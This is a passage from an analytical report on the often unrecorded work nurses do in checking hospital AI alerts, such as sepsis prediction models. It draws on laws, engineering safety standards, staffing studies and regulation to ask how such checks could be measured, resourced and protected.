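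The coalition was reasonably concerned about mistaken overrides, since nurses in San Diego had wrongly dismissed some alerts and a hospital needs to be able to review such decisions. But "unrestrained" seems too strong. According to Capitol Weekly, the bill would have protected workers from retaliation based solely on an override within their scope of practice, so a hospital could have argued that it was disciplining a nurse for poor care. It would often be hard to prove which reason was the real one. In his veto, Newsom said that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacked medical expertise.

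Newsom also signed SB 503, which may help nurses get the knowledge they need. According to Holland & Knight, it requires developers to tell hospitals about a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks and performance. Nurses will benefit only if hospitals pass on the relevant parts, such as which patients an alert or its protocol may not suit.

US Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025. According to PolicySoup's summary, the bill would require hospitals and other covered organisations to allow timely overrides, train staff and include workers who are not managers on an AI committee. MeriTalk reported that Markey said he had heard from nurses who could not override software without permission, but this does not show how common such rules are. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

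If a case like Hart's happened in California in 2027, AB 1979 would require the hospital to have taken reasonable steps to protect the nurse's judgment. The hospital might point to a written policy that lets nurses override alerts. The nurse might reply that the policy meant little if a charge nurse could still order the fluids because of the alert. A licensing board or court would have to decide whether the policy was enough. In the emergency department, the nurse would still need a physician to order a different treatment.

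## Whether this work counts as a safety barrier

Adam Hart stopped a treatment that he thought would harm a dialysis patient, so he acted as a safety barrier in the broad sense. Before relying on nurses to do this, a hospital would need to know which errors they can catch, how often they catch them, and whether anyone would notice if they stopped checking. The answers vary between deployments because staff saw different things and had different powers.

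| Setting | Who stands between output and action | What they can see | Errors they can stop | Written procedure or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, sepsis | Rapid response team (RRT) nurse elsewhere in the hospital, then the emergency physician | Colour of the card and the full record, but not the patient | Forgotten treatment steps; some false alarms | Calls, follow-up and a note; chart review in later descriptions |
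| San Diego, sepsis | Emergency nurse | Patient, record and main reasons for the score | False alarms | The nurse's answer to each alert, but not whether a conversation followed |
| Stanford, deterioration | Ward nurse and physicians together | Patient, record and each measurement's effect on the score | False alarms; failure to act on a known risk | Discussion within two hours, with its participants and decisions |
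| Rotterdam, pressure ulcers | Ward nurse | Patient, record and a list of patients at risk | False alarms; missed patients, if the nurse notices the risk | Care plans, but no way to record disagreement |
| Hospital X, kidney injury | Ward staff | Patient, blood results and the prompt | False alarms; missed cases, if someone suspects them | Time of each alert; kidney injury on the handover checklist |
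| Hospital Y, kidney injury | Two specialist nurses, then ward staff | Alerts and blood results | False alarms; delays over missing earlier results | Specialist posts and a checklist of tasks |
| Thai clinics, eye disease | Clinic nurse | Patient and photograph | Poor photographs | Referral of every patient with an unusable image, until the researchers changed the rule |
| Nevada, sepsis protocol | Bedside nurse | Patient, including the dialysis catheter | Unsuitable treatment | Protocol to give fluids |
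| AI scribes | Physician who held the consultation | Draft note, plus memory of the patient | Omissions and invented details | Every edit, but not whether the physician read an unedited note |

The records mostly show what the software produced and how staff formally responded. Judging a nurse's check requires knowing what the nurse looked at before responding, which the records seldom show.

### What engineers require of a protective layer

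Chemical engineers use a stricter term than "safety barrier", the independent protection layer (IPL). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop a dangerous sequence of events, regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. The entry lists seven attributes, including reliability, access security and control over later changes. The consultancy Primatech says a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable. In a hospital, availability needs separate attention, because a capable nurse may be busy with another patient when an alert arrives.

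Independence matters because engineers multiply the failure rates of the layers. Suppose a dangerous error occurs ten times a year and two checks each miss one error in ten. If the checks fail independently, an error gets past both about once in ten years. If whatever defeats one check also defeats the other, an error gets through about once a year, the same rate as with a single check.

Engineers accept people as protection layers. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, argue that a person responding to an alarm can be a great safeguard, partly because people can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. The nurses did something similar with sepsis alerts.

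For a person's response to count as a safety barrier, they should normally be able to finish it within half the time available before the harmful outcome. Everyone who might have to respond needs training, including staff who cover for illness and holidays. The site must also show that the response works, for example through drills, and audit that evidence, typically after one year and then every five years.

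Bridges and colleagues let a site assume, without further calculation, that a person will fail one time in ten if four conditions hold. The person must have at least 15 minutes to act, have explicit criteria and instructions, not depend on several people in a critical response, and be able to see whether the action worked.

Duke's arrangement would not qualify for this assumption because a nurse's call led to treatment only if the physician agreed and emergency department (ED) staff then carried out the orders. To claim a particular success rate, Duke would have needed a more detailed estimate or its own data, and it has published neither.

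### Errors the nurses were well placed to stop

According to Primatech, a safeguard can qualify as a protection layer for one hazard and not for another. The Duke nurses come closest to qualifying as a protection layer against forgotten follow-up. If ED staff omitted a blood culture or a repeat lactate test, the RRT nurse had no part in the omission. This satisfies a rule in the engineering paper that a site cannot count on the person who made an error to correct it, because the fatigue, overload or inexperience that caused the error may persist.

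The nurse also knew what to look for and could see in the record whether the missing item had appeared. A hospital could audit this by comparing when each item was due, when the nurse phoned about it and when staff completed it. But the nurse still depended on ED staff to act on the reminder, and if they forgot a test because the department was overwhelmed, they might also have been too busy to respond.

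Hart's case shows that a bedside nurse can be an effective barrier against unsuitable treatment. The danger came from the protocol, and he recognised it from a catheter he could see, so his check was largely independent of the software. It was much weaker on availability, because it depended on a nurse willing to refuse and a physician who happened to be nearby.

The nurses were less independent of the software when they judged false alarms. But the Duke nurses also read ED staff's notes, which the model did not use, so they could recognise some false alarms that the model could not. San Diego's nurses could also look at the patient. Nurses at both hospitals therefore probably caught some false alarms, but neither hospital has published what share.

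### Shared records, distance and deference

Apart from the notes, the Duke nurses and the model relied on much the same data. A blood pressure entered incorrectly, or not yet entered, could mislead both. A chart review is therefore better for checking how the model interprets the record than for checking whether the record is right.

A bedside nurse might notice that a recorded blood pressure did not fit the patient's appearance, but an RRT nurse had to ask the physician how the patient looked and rely on the answer.

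Nurses' deference to physicians weakened the check further. If a physician has examined a patient and failed to suspect sepsis, the RRT nurse's call returns the question to that same physician, who makes the final decision. The call gives the physician new information and may prompt a second look, but by the engineers' rule, a hospital could not treat the second judgment as independent of the first. The check would be stronger if the nurse could ask another physician to see the patient.

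Waiting for more data could also make the response too slow. If a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis in four hours, the engineers' rule of thumb allows two hours for the response. A nurse who waits one hour for laboratory results and then needs another hour or two to reach the physician has taken at least the full two hours. This example is worse than usual, since most of the nurses Sandhu interviewed had little trouble reaching physicians. The rule also fits sepsis only loosely, because sepsis has no fixed point after which treatment is useless.

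San Diego's nurses were closer to their patients, but they received an alert only when they opened the patient's chart. On a crowded night, a patient whose chart nobody had opened might also be one nobody had examined recently.

Hospital Y had a different problem with availability, since two specialist nurses working standard hours could cover less than half of each week. The hospital would have to find out what happened to alerts when neither was on duty before it counted the nurses as a protection layer at night.

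All of these checks protect patients least when the software scores them low. Duke's application displayed every patient in the ED, including those at medium risk (orange cards) and low risk (yellow cards), so an RRT nurse could have investigated one of them. But the protocol required calls only about red and black cards.

In San Diego, a low score produced no alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases. About 20 of every 100 patients who were going to develop sepsis would therefore trigger no alert and would depend on ordinary care, however carefully nurses reviewed the alerts they received.

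### What a nurse's filter does to 100 alerts

Suppose software flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. A nurse reviews all 100 and passes on 90% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones. Physicians then get 50 calls instead of 100, and 18 of the 50 are about patients with sepsis, so the positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 20% to 36%. But the nurse has also held back the flags for two patients with sepsis.

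This nurse stops 48 of the 80 false alarms and lets 32 through, a failure rate of 40%. That is four times the rate the engineers allow a site to assume for a suitable human response. A hospital might still accept it, because a false alarm that reaches a physician usually takes a few minutes of the physician's time, and the physician can still decide against treatment. The hospital should be much less willing to accept a 40% failure rate for a check on dangerous drugs.

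The filter's effect on patients with sepsis depends on how physicians respond to the calls. If physicians act on every true case they hear about, the filtered calls lead to treatment for 18 patients. Without the filter, physicians would get 100 calls, 20 of them true cases, and would have to act on 18 of those 20 to do as well. The filter therefore helps patients with sepsis only if the extra 50 calls would cause physicians to overlook more than two of the 20 true cases.

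Neglect on that scale is plausible, because Duke's nurses dismissed many alerts under the earlier system, but those were pop-ups, and a phone call is harder to ignore. The two patients held back might also get treatment if their physicians recognised sepsis unaided. In San Diego, if the nurse had answered "no infection suspected", there would be no second alert for these patients for at least eight hours.

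Duke's original protocol required a call about every high-risk patient, so it did not permit this kind of filtering. Nurses who followed it could improve the timing and content of the calls but not their PPV. The calculation applies better to San Diego, where nurses said they would notify a physician about roughly 55% of alerts.

It also partly applies to Duke after the hospital relaxed that rule. But PPV is a poor measure of the change. If a nurse skips a call about a patient already being treated for sepsis, the physician avoids an unnecessary interruption, but the PPV of the remaining calls may fall because the skipped flag was correct.

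### How to describe "nurse reviews the chart"

A flowchart might show the nurse's check as a single box labelled "nurse reviews the chart". A safety team can't learn from that label what the nurse needs to do the review well, or what could delay it. Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) describes each activity by six aspects. The entries below use the chart review at Duke as an example.

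| Aspect | What it covers | Entry for "nurse reviews the chart" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity or what it works on | A red or black card appears on the nurse's tablet |
| Output | What the activity produces | A decision to call now, wait or make no call, and a short account of the patient's case |
| Precondition | What must be in place first | ED staff have entered enough notes, vital signs and test results |
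| Resource | What the activity needs or uses up | A nurse who knows sepsis, access to the record and uninterrupted time |
| Control | What guides or limits the activity | Training, the rules on when to call and the physician's authority over diagnosis |
| Time | What affects its timing or duration | Hourly scores, treatment deadlines, shift changes and emergencies elsewhere |

The entry for output includes a decision not to call, which became an option only after Duke relaxed its rule, so a description of the original protocol would have to omit it. The entry also includes the account of the patient's case. Sendak and colleagues quote an interviewee who described reading the chart before the physician's questions as "due diligence". A safety team that saw the review only as a filter might conclude that a more accurate model could replace it. If the team made that change, physicians would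 lose the explanation that came with the call.

FRAM also connects activities to one another. An ED nurse who enters a blood pressure helps meet a precondition for the chart review, and the review's output becomes the input to the phone call. The safety team asks how each activity varies on an ordinary day and what happens when several variations coincide.

For example, laboratory results might arrive 40 minutes late. The RRT nurse then spends 45 minutes at a cardiac arrest and another 30 waiting for the ED to finish changing shifts. The physician hears about the patient nearly two hours after the flag, although everyone acted sensibly. The team might have considered each delay acceptable on its own.

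The hospital could not learn from the description how often the check works. To find out, it would have to record when the software flagged each patient, when the nurse reviewed the chart, what the nurse decided and why, and when the physician responded. It would also need to know which patients had sepsis, including those the nurse did not refer to the physician and a sample of those the software never flagged.

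### What the rules require of hospitals

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0160, an English clinical safety standard, requires organisations that deploy and use health IT to assess and manage the clinical risks of doing so. An English hospital introducing a sepsis alert would therefore have to consider how staff would use it, as well as how accurate it was. But if the hospital's flowchart omits a chart review, its safety documents could easily omit it too.

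Health organisations must currently "have regard to" the standard, which is weaker than a duty to comply. A legal change in July 2025 allowed for a stronger duty, which NHS England expects future revisions to use. The 2018 version was still active in July 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). A consultation on improving the standard closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI, and focus groups it held in 2025 asked for stronger monitoring once a system is in use.

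The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with the person doing the checking. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it in the workplace. The amended text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, keeps the same wording for the oversight duty.

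"Necessary support" could reasonably include time to review alerts, but Article 26 does not mention time or staffing levels, and it lets organisations decide how to organise their own resources. Automatic logs would also miss much of the work. They could record which button a nurse pressed, but not a phone call made outside the software or a conversation at the bedside.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisational chart is not enough to show human oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, where to escalate a problem and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. By this test, San Diego's published procedure has a clear trigger and records the nurse's answer, but it lacks an escalation route for a nurse whose physician does not reply.

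These duties do not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, the date Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* gave when negotiators agreed to the delay. The legal framework may change before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a European Commission proposal to make medical device law the primary framework for such products.

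A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that the FDA still treats as devices. National Law Review found the FDA's position less clear, because the agency had removed most, but not all, of the language that automatically denied the exemption to time-critical software.

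Whether a sepsis alert counts as a device matters more to its developer than to the nurse who receives it. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance applies to software functions and does not regulate clinical practice. It therefore does not require hospitals to show that nurses have time to review alerts or can reach a physician who will act on them. California's new law on clinical judgment comes closer by protecting a right to disagree with software, but it does not guarantee time to check it.

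### Whether writing the work down would damage it

One objection to formalising this work is that much of it depends on discretion. The Duke nurses decided when to phone and how to begin. Opening with "How are you?" was a way to find out whether the physician had time to listen. If the hospital required every nurse to ask it, a nurse might do so and carry on regardless of the answer.

Targets can also reward staff for completing a record rather than doing the work it describes. In Rotterdam, for example, a green tick appeared beside care plans that contained no preventive measures. Stanford's target for completed discussions carried a similar risk, because a nurse under pressure could fill in the form after a very brief conversation. If a hospital counted chart reviews, some nurses might open more charts and read each one less carefully.

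Nurses might also become defensive. Suppose the nurse in the filtering example has to give a written reason for every flag held back, and worries that a manager or lawyer will read it. The nurse starts passing on 95% of true flags and 70% of false ones. Physicians now receive 75 calls, 19 of them about patients with sepsis, and the PPV drops from 36% to about 25%. They hear about one more patient with sepsis, but also get 24 more false alarms. This might be worthwhile, but if the extra calls made physicians less attentive, the change could do more harm than good.

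These are good reasons to be careful about what a hospital writes down, but they do not justify leaving the work undocumented. If managers do not know that nurses are checking the alerts, they cannot give the nurses enough time for it and may remove the check by accident.

Chemical plants also need operators to use judgment. Bridges and colleagues recommend troubleshooting guides rather than a fixed script, because a plant can rarely predict the exact conditions in which someone will have to act. A guide covers any immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to fix or bypass the problem.

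A hospital could write a similar guide for sepsis alerts. It might set a time limit for reviewing the record, state when the nurse may decide not to call, and name another physician to try if the first does not answer. It could leave the wording of the call to the nurse. This would protect useful discretion while removing some of the uncertainty that nurses otherwise manage alone. For example, a nurse could call the second physician instead of having to decide whether to interrupt the first during a resuscitation.

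A hospital could also test this work without scrutinising every decision, by running drills on a copy of the application filled with invented patients, like the one Duke used for training. The drills would include cases with known answers. If one nurse reviewed 20 invented patients with sepsis and held back two, the observed failure rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 32%. If ten equally skilled nurses each reviewed 20 such patients and held back 20 in total, the plausible range would narrow to roughly 6% to 15%.

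Pooling the results would give a better estimate and make it harder to blame one nurse for a few mistakes. Drills would probably still overstate how well the check works, because nurses would know they were being tested and would have fewer interruptions, so the hospital would need to compare the results with a sample of real cases. Nurses would have less reason to be defensive if the hospital used that sample to decide how many nurses the work required rather than to rank them.

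## What happens when the work is cut, moved or automated

None of the studies described so far took staff away from a running hospital AI system and measured what happened to patients. Hospitals publish results when they introduce software, but a hospital that later reassigns the nurses who handle its alerts has little reason to write a paper about it. Even the research on introducing such software is hard to combine. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of work published between 2010 and May 2025, did not pool results because the studies differed too much in design and in what they measured.

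The indirect evidence varies in quality. Studies of nurse staffing cover hundreds of thousands of patients and count deaths, but do not involve AI. Studies of direct alerts involve the right kind of software, but do not compare the alerts with a nurse's call. Tests of language models that read patients' notes measure how often the software is right, but do not show that a hospital can do without the nurse.

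### Nurse staffing and deaths from sepsis

Lasater and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of hospital nurse-to-patient staffing ratios and sepsis bundles on patient outcomes*, linked Medicare claims from 2017 with a large survey of nurses in New York State. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 12% higher odds that a patient with sepsis would die in hospital and 7% higher odds of death within 60 days, after adjusting for how well hospitals complied with the SEP-1 sepsis bundle. Compliance had a weaker association with deaths than staffing did. According to a summary of the study, *effect of nurse staffing ratios on sepsis care*, a 10% change in compliance was associated with a 5% change in hospital deaths.

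A larger study found much the same. *Hospital nurse staffing and sepsis protocol compliance and outcomes* (Dierkes, Aiken and colleagues, 2022) covered 252,699 Medicare patients with sepsis in 537 hospitals across six states. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 9% higher odds of death within 30 days. About 23% of the patients died within that time, so an increase of that size would raise the risk to about 24.6%, or 16 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Better compliance with the SEP-1 sepsis protocol was associated only with slightly shorter stays.

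The comparison between staffing and compliance slightly understates the effect of compliance relative to staffing, because it uses a larger change in staffing. Among the 537 hospitals, the standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical hospital lies from the average) was one patient per nurse for staffing and 17 percentage points for compliance. One extra patient per nurse is therefore a full standard deviation, while 10 points of compliance is about 0.6 of one.

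Cimiotti, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries*, measured staffing differently, as hours of registered nursing per patient per day, in 1,958 hospitals. The average was 6.2 hours, and each extra hour was associated with 3% lower odds of death within 60 days. They projected that 6,360 of the 182,346 deaths in their data would not have happened if every hospital had provided at least nine hours.

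That projection assumes that the extra hours caused the difference in deaths, which a comparison of hospitals in a single year cannot establish. Well-staffed hospitals may also have better equipment or more specialists. Before Cimiotti and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the link between nursing hours and deaths was too weak to distinguish from chance, so the result depends on whether they chose the right adjustments.

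*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, reports a far larger effect. Patients whose wards provided more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed had a 59% lower risk of death than other patients. Staffing alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large. Sicker patients need more nursing hours, so they are less likely to get 90% of what they need, and they are also more likely to die.

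A reform in Queensland, Australia, provides better evidence of cause and effect because researchers could follow what happened after staffing changed in some hospitals. In 2016 the state set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals, with one nurse to four patients on day shifts, according to India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that had no such rule, before the reform and two years after it, using data on 489,155 patients.

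The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the rule and rose by 7% in the others, though that rise could be chance. Where staffing improved by one fewer patient per nurse, the odds of death fell by 7% (confidence interval 1% to 14%). Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to the rule, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result.

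All of these studies would miss the work Duke's nurses did. The studies' patient data end in 2018, and Sepsis Watch launched in November of that year. Dierkes and colleagues asked nurses on general wards how many patients each had cared for on their last shift, and that average would not include an RRT nurse who calls the ED about other people's patients. The Queensland study also sampled patients from general medical and surgical wards, according to Queensland Health. Cimiotti and colleagues divided a hospital's total nursing hours by its patient days. If Duke stopped the calls and gave the nurses other duties, its total nursing hours would stay the same.

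The staffing studies do support the more general point that nurses' time with patients probably saves lives. That is a reason not to use an alert as grounds for cutting nursing posts, and equally a reason to worry about an alert that takes a nurse away from the bedside for several hours a day.

### Showing the score directly to clinicians

A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports good results from Epic's sepsis model at one health system. It covers 101,138 hospital stays, including 14,254 between 21 August and 26 December 2024, after the model "became visible to clinicians". The researchers trained a statistical model on the earlier stays and used it to predict what would have happened without Epic's software.

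| Outcome | Predicted without the software | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stays | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Patients given antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

The abstract does not specify whether these clinicians were nurses or physicians, or whether anyone screened the scores first. The health system may have had someone in a role similar to that of Duke's nurse, so the preprint is weak evidence that a hospital can do without one.

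The fall in deaths is also suspiciously large. The predicted rate of 1.82% would have meant about 259 deaths, and the actual rate of 1.21% meant about 172, a difference of 87. If one in three of the predicted deaths involved sepsis, as in American hospitals generally, that would be about 86 deaths, and the software would have had to prevent practically all of them. The prediction was probably too high. The earlier period included a full winter, when more people have serious infections, but the period with the software ended in December and missed most of the winter. The health system may also have made other improvements in those months.

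Fewer patients than predicted received antibiotics, which is more reassuring because one worry about direct alerts is that physicians will treat every flagged patient to be safe. The same seasonal problem applies, since fewer infections would also mean fewer antibiotics.

Physicians sometimes act on alerts sent directly to them. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study, apparently the MetroHealth one discussed earlier, in which physicians received the alerts and patients got antibiotics sooner. The study is better evidence than the preprint because it had a concurrent comparison group. But that group had no alerts, so the study doesn't show whether a call from a nurse would have worked even better.

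A hospital that removes the nurse may also have to change the software's settings. When researchers criticised the accuracy of Epic's model, the company replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". It recommended a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

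In the earlier example, the nurse passed on 50 of 100 flags, including 18 of the 20 correct ones. Suppose the hospital removes the nurse and raises the threshold until only 50 flags remain, of which 15 are correct. Physicians get as many interruptions as before, but three fewer of the flags are correct. With a better model, the higher threshold might keep 19 of the 20 correct flags, one more than the nurse did. A hospital could use its own records to compare the two methods before changing anything, if it had kept both the scores and the nurses' decisions.

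### Remote teams, language models and calling agents

Some hospitals move the work to a central team instead of cutting it, as Duke partly did. At Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, the central team watches the screen, but the bedside nurse still has to examine the patient, decide whether the alert makes sense and find a physician. Elven Mitchell, a nurse there, objected to this extra work.

UC San Diego has automated part of the chart review. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how the language model added to COMPOSER in May 2024 handles borderline scores. It searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation uses these signs to rank possible diagnoses. For borderline scores, the software sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model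 also finds a suspected bacterial infection. High scores trigger an alert regardless of the notes.

In six weeks of live use, covering 754 patient visits, 58.2% of alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone. Both versions caught 70.8% of sepsis cases. For every 100 correct alerts, nurses would see about 72 false ones instead of 298. Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so some of these alerts may still have been useful.

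The improvement would look smaller in an ordinary emergency department, where sepsis is less common. Sepsis was present in 18.4% of the visits studied, compared with 6.5% of adult visits at Duke. If the published rates count patients, the same software would have a PPV of about 30% at Duke's rate of sepsis. Without COMPOSER's score, the language model caught only about a third of sepsis cases from the notes, and about a third of its alerts were correct.

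The alert still goes to a nurse, who has to look at the patient and decide whether to tell the physician. The software has taken over much of the search for other explanations, such as a chronic lung condition that accounts for fast breathing. The remaining false alarms are likely to be the hard ones, in patients who do have an infection. The nurse's check also adds less protection than before, because the software now reads the notes too, and a misleading note can lead both to the same mistake.

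Another San Diego project uses a language model to check treatment after patients leave the emergency department. Syfrah (2026), which copies public trial records, lists a trial that randomised 66 emergency physicians. For half of them, the software reviewed each patient's record when the patient left, checked whether care had met SEP-1 and sent the physician individual feedback. The other half got the usual feedback three to four months later, from staff who had read a small sample of records by hand. The trial finished in December 2025, and the record contains no results.

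This replaces the work of staff who review charts for quality reports. It doesn't replace the RRT nurse's follow-up calls, because the feedback arrives after the patient has left the ED, too late to get that patient a missing blood culture. If physicians learn from the feedback to order the whole bundle, fewer of these calls might be needed later.

At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya now makes some of the phone calls that nurses used to make. It calls patients before they have a stent fitted, gives them instructions and answers their questions. The unit's director told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, which is about nine hours a week, or roughly a quarter of a full-time post. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital, told the New York City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. The article does not mention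 whether the 200 hours account for the time spent checking.

Sofiya's calls are also easier to automate than Duke's. Patients expect the call, most of them need similar information, and nobody has to be persuaded. An agent that phoned emergency physicians about possible sepsis would have to avoid interrupting at the wrong time, answer questions about the patient, and detect when a physician had agreed without really listening. It might do some of this well, but physicians learned to ignore pop-ups, and they could learn to hang up on a machine more easily than on a colleague.

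### How many hours the calls would take

Duke has not published how long its nurses spent on each flagged patient. An earlier calculation used 10 minutes. The figures below are based on an assumed 15 minutes, to allow more time for reading the notes and waiting for a physician to come to the phone.

Each high-risk alert takes the nurse 15 minutes, so Duke's maximum of four an hour fills the entire hour and leaves no time for a cardiac arrest or other emergency. That maximum is workable only if the number of alerts rarely reaches it.

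On an average day, 21 flagged patients would take 5.25 hours. Three departments of the same size would have 63 flagged patients, who would take 15.75 hours. Cimiotti and colleagues put a full-time nurse's working year at 1,768 hours, so one department would need about 1.1 full-time posts and three would need about 3.25. Duke's two community hospitals might well have fewer flags, but *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* does not include their numbers.

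One remote nurse might not be able to cover all three departments, even though the work takes only 15.75 hours out of 24, because flags do not arrive evenly. If they came at random at these average rates, a nurse covering one department would get more than four in an hour about once every three weeks, while a nurse covering all three would get that many about three times a day. Real peaks would be worse, because emergency departments are busier at some hours than others.

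These totals leave out follow-up. If 10 patients a day needed treatment in a department, and the nurse spent five minutes checking each one at three hours and again at six, follow-up would add an hour and 40 minutes a day.

### How the loss could go unnoticed

If a hospital gives its RRT nurses more duties elsewhere, they might have 3.5 hours a day for the 21 patients instead of 5.25. They would more likely give each patient 10 minutes than review 14 properly and ignore the other seven.

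The effects would not be obvious on the first day. The nurse would still look at the laboratory values on the tablet but would stop reading the notes, and would make some calls an hour later, after the physician had already examined the patient. The nurse would have less to tell the physician, and a physician who had heard several calls with nothing new would start to cut them short. Nurses might then delay the calls further, since they seemed to achieve little. This sequence is hypothetical, but Duke's physicians did complain about calls that told them what they already knew, even when the nurses were reading the charts.

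If the nurses stopped calling altogether, the people responsible for the software would see nothing wrong. Duke built one tool to monitor the data connections and another to display daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs. During the pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time. All of these figures could stay the same without the nurses' calls.

The model's measured accuracy could stay the same too, because it depends on which patients had sepsis, not on what staff did about the flags. Some of the harm might also go uncounted, because Duke's 2017 definition of sepsis required a blood culture. If a late call meant that nobody ordered one, the patient would not count as a missed case.

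Duke's weekly compliance figures could move in the wrong direction because they covered only patients on the Treatment page. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and physicians agree to treat 80 of them after a call. Sixty of the 80 get the three-hour items on time, as do five of the other 20. The weekly report counts only those 80 and shows 75% compliance, while the figure for all 100 is 65%.

After the cut, nurses who call physicians persuade them less often, and only the 50 most obvious cases reach the Treatment page. Forty-two of those get the items on time, as do 13 of the other 50. The report counts only the cases on the Treatment page, so it now shows an apparent improvement to 84%, while the true figure for all 100 cases has dropped to 55%.

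A hospital would need other measures to detect this, and each could change for innocent reasons.

| Measure | What a loss would look like | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the flag to the chart review, and to the call | Longer waits, especially at busy hours | More flags, or physicians who are slow to answer |
| Flagged patients whose charts nobody reviews | A larger share | Patients who leave the department quickly |
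| Calls made after the physician has already acted | A larger share | Physicians who have become quicker to suspect sepsis |
| Flags that staff dismiss, and how many of those patients develop sepsis | More dismissals, with more sepsis among them | A change in the model or the patients |
| Time to antibiotics for all patients with sepsis, flagged or not | Longer | Crowding, or delays in the pharmacy |
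| Nurse hours spent on alerts | Fewer hours for the same number of flags | Better software |

Duke reported the median time that patients stayed on the Triage page, but a median can hide long waits. If 13 of the day's 21 patients wait 20 minutes and the other eight wait three hours, the median is still 20 minutes. A hospital should also report wait times for the 10% of patients who waited longest.

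Duke could have got an early warning from two numbers it already collected, how many patients appeared on the Triage page each day and how many moved to the Treatment page. If 21 patients had still appeared each day but the number moving to treatment had dropped from 10 to 6, someone would have had a reason to ask the nurses what had changed.

Bundle compliance is a poor warning sign even when it covers everyone. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* followed 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 US hospitals before and after Medicare introduced SEP-1. Lactate testing increased immediately, but the share of patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice did not improve. Hospitals can get better at one item in the bundle without any visible benefit to patients. Deaths matter more, but based on the earlier sample sizes, one emergency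 department would need about two years of patients to detect even a fairly large change, while the delays and dismissals would show up within weeks.

### How much of the work better design could remove

There is a good argument that hospitals should eliminate some of this work. A nurse who phones a physician about a patient already on antibiotics is making up for software that does not account for the antibiotics, and keeping such unnecessary work is a poor way to value nurses. San Diego and Duke both found ways to avoid some of it.

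Developers also claim to have reduced alerts. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says its model flagged 27% fewer patients than a common set of sepsis criteria while catching more cases, and that a Colorado health system got 19% fewer alerts than with an older warning score. These are a vendor's figures, and fewer alerts than a crude score produces may still be too many. San Diego's results with the language model are more impressive, because false alarms fell by about three-quarters and the software caught as many cases.

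Even so, a cut of that size would save Duke's nurses only a little over an hour a day. Of the seven high-risk patients a day, about 1.4 would be correct flags and 5.6 would be false alarms. Removing three-quarters of the false alarms would leave 2.8 patients, at 15 minutes each. The other 14 patients already met the fixed criteria for sepsis, so a better prediction would not remove them from the list, and the daily total would fall from 5.25 hours to 4.2. Duke's decision to skip patients who were already under treatment may have saved more time, although the nurses still had to open the chart to check.

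One way to tell waste from useful work is to ask whether the task would remain if the software were never wrong. Nurses would no longer have to screen out false alarms, and if the software also gave its reasons, they would not have to guess why a card was red. But someone would still have to notice that nobody had given the antibiotics a physician ordered, and reach a physician who was busy with another patient. Adam Hart's patient would still have needed a nurse who saw the dialysis catheter.

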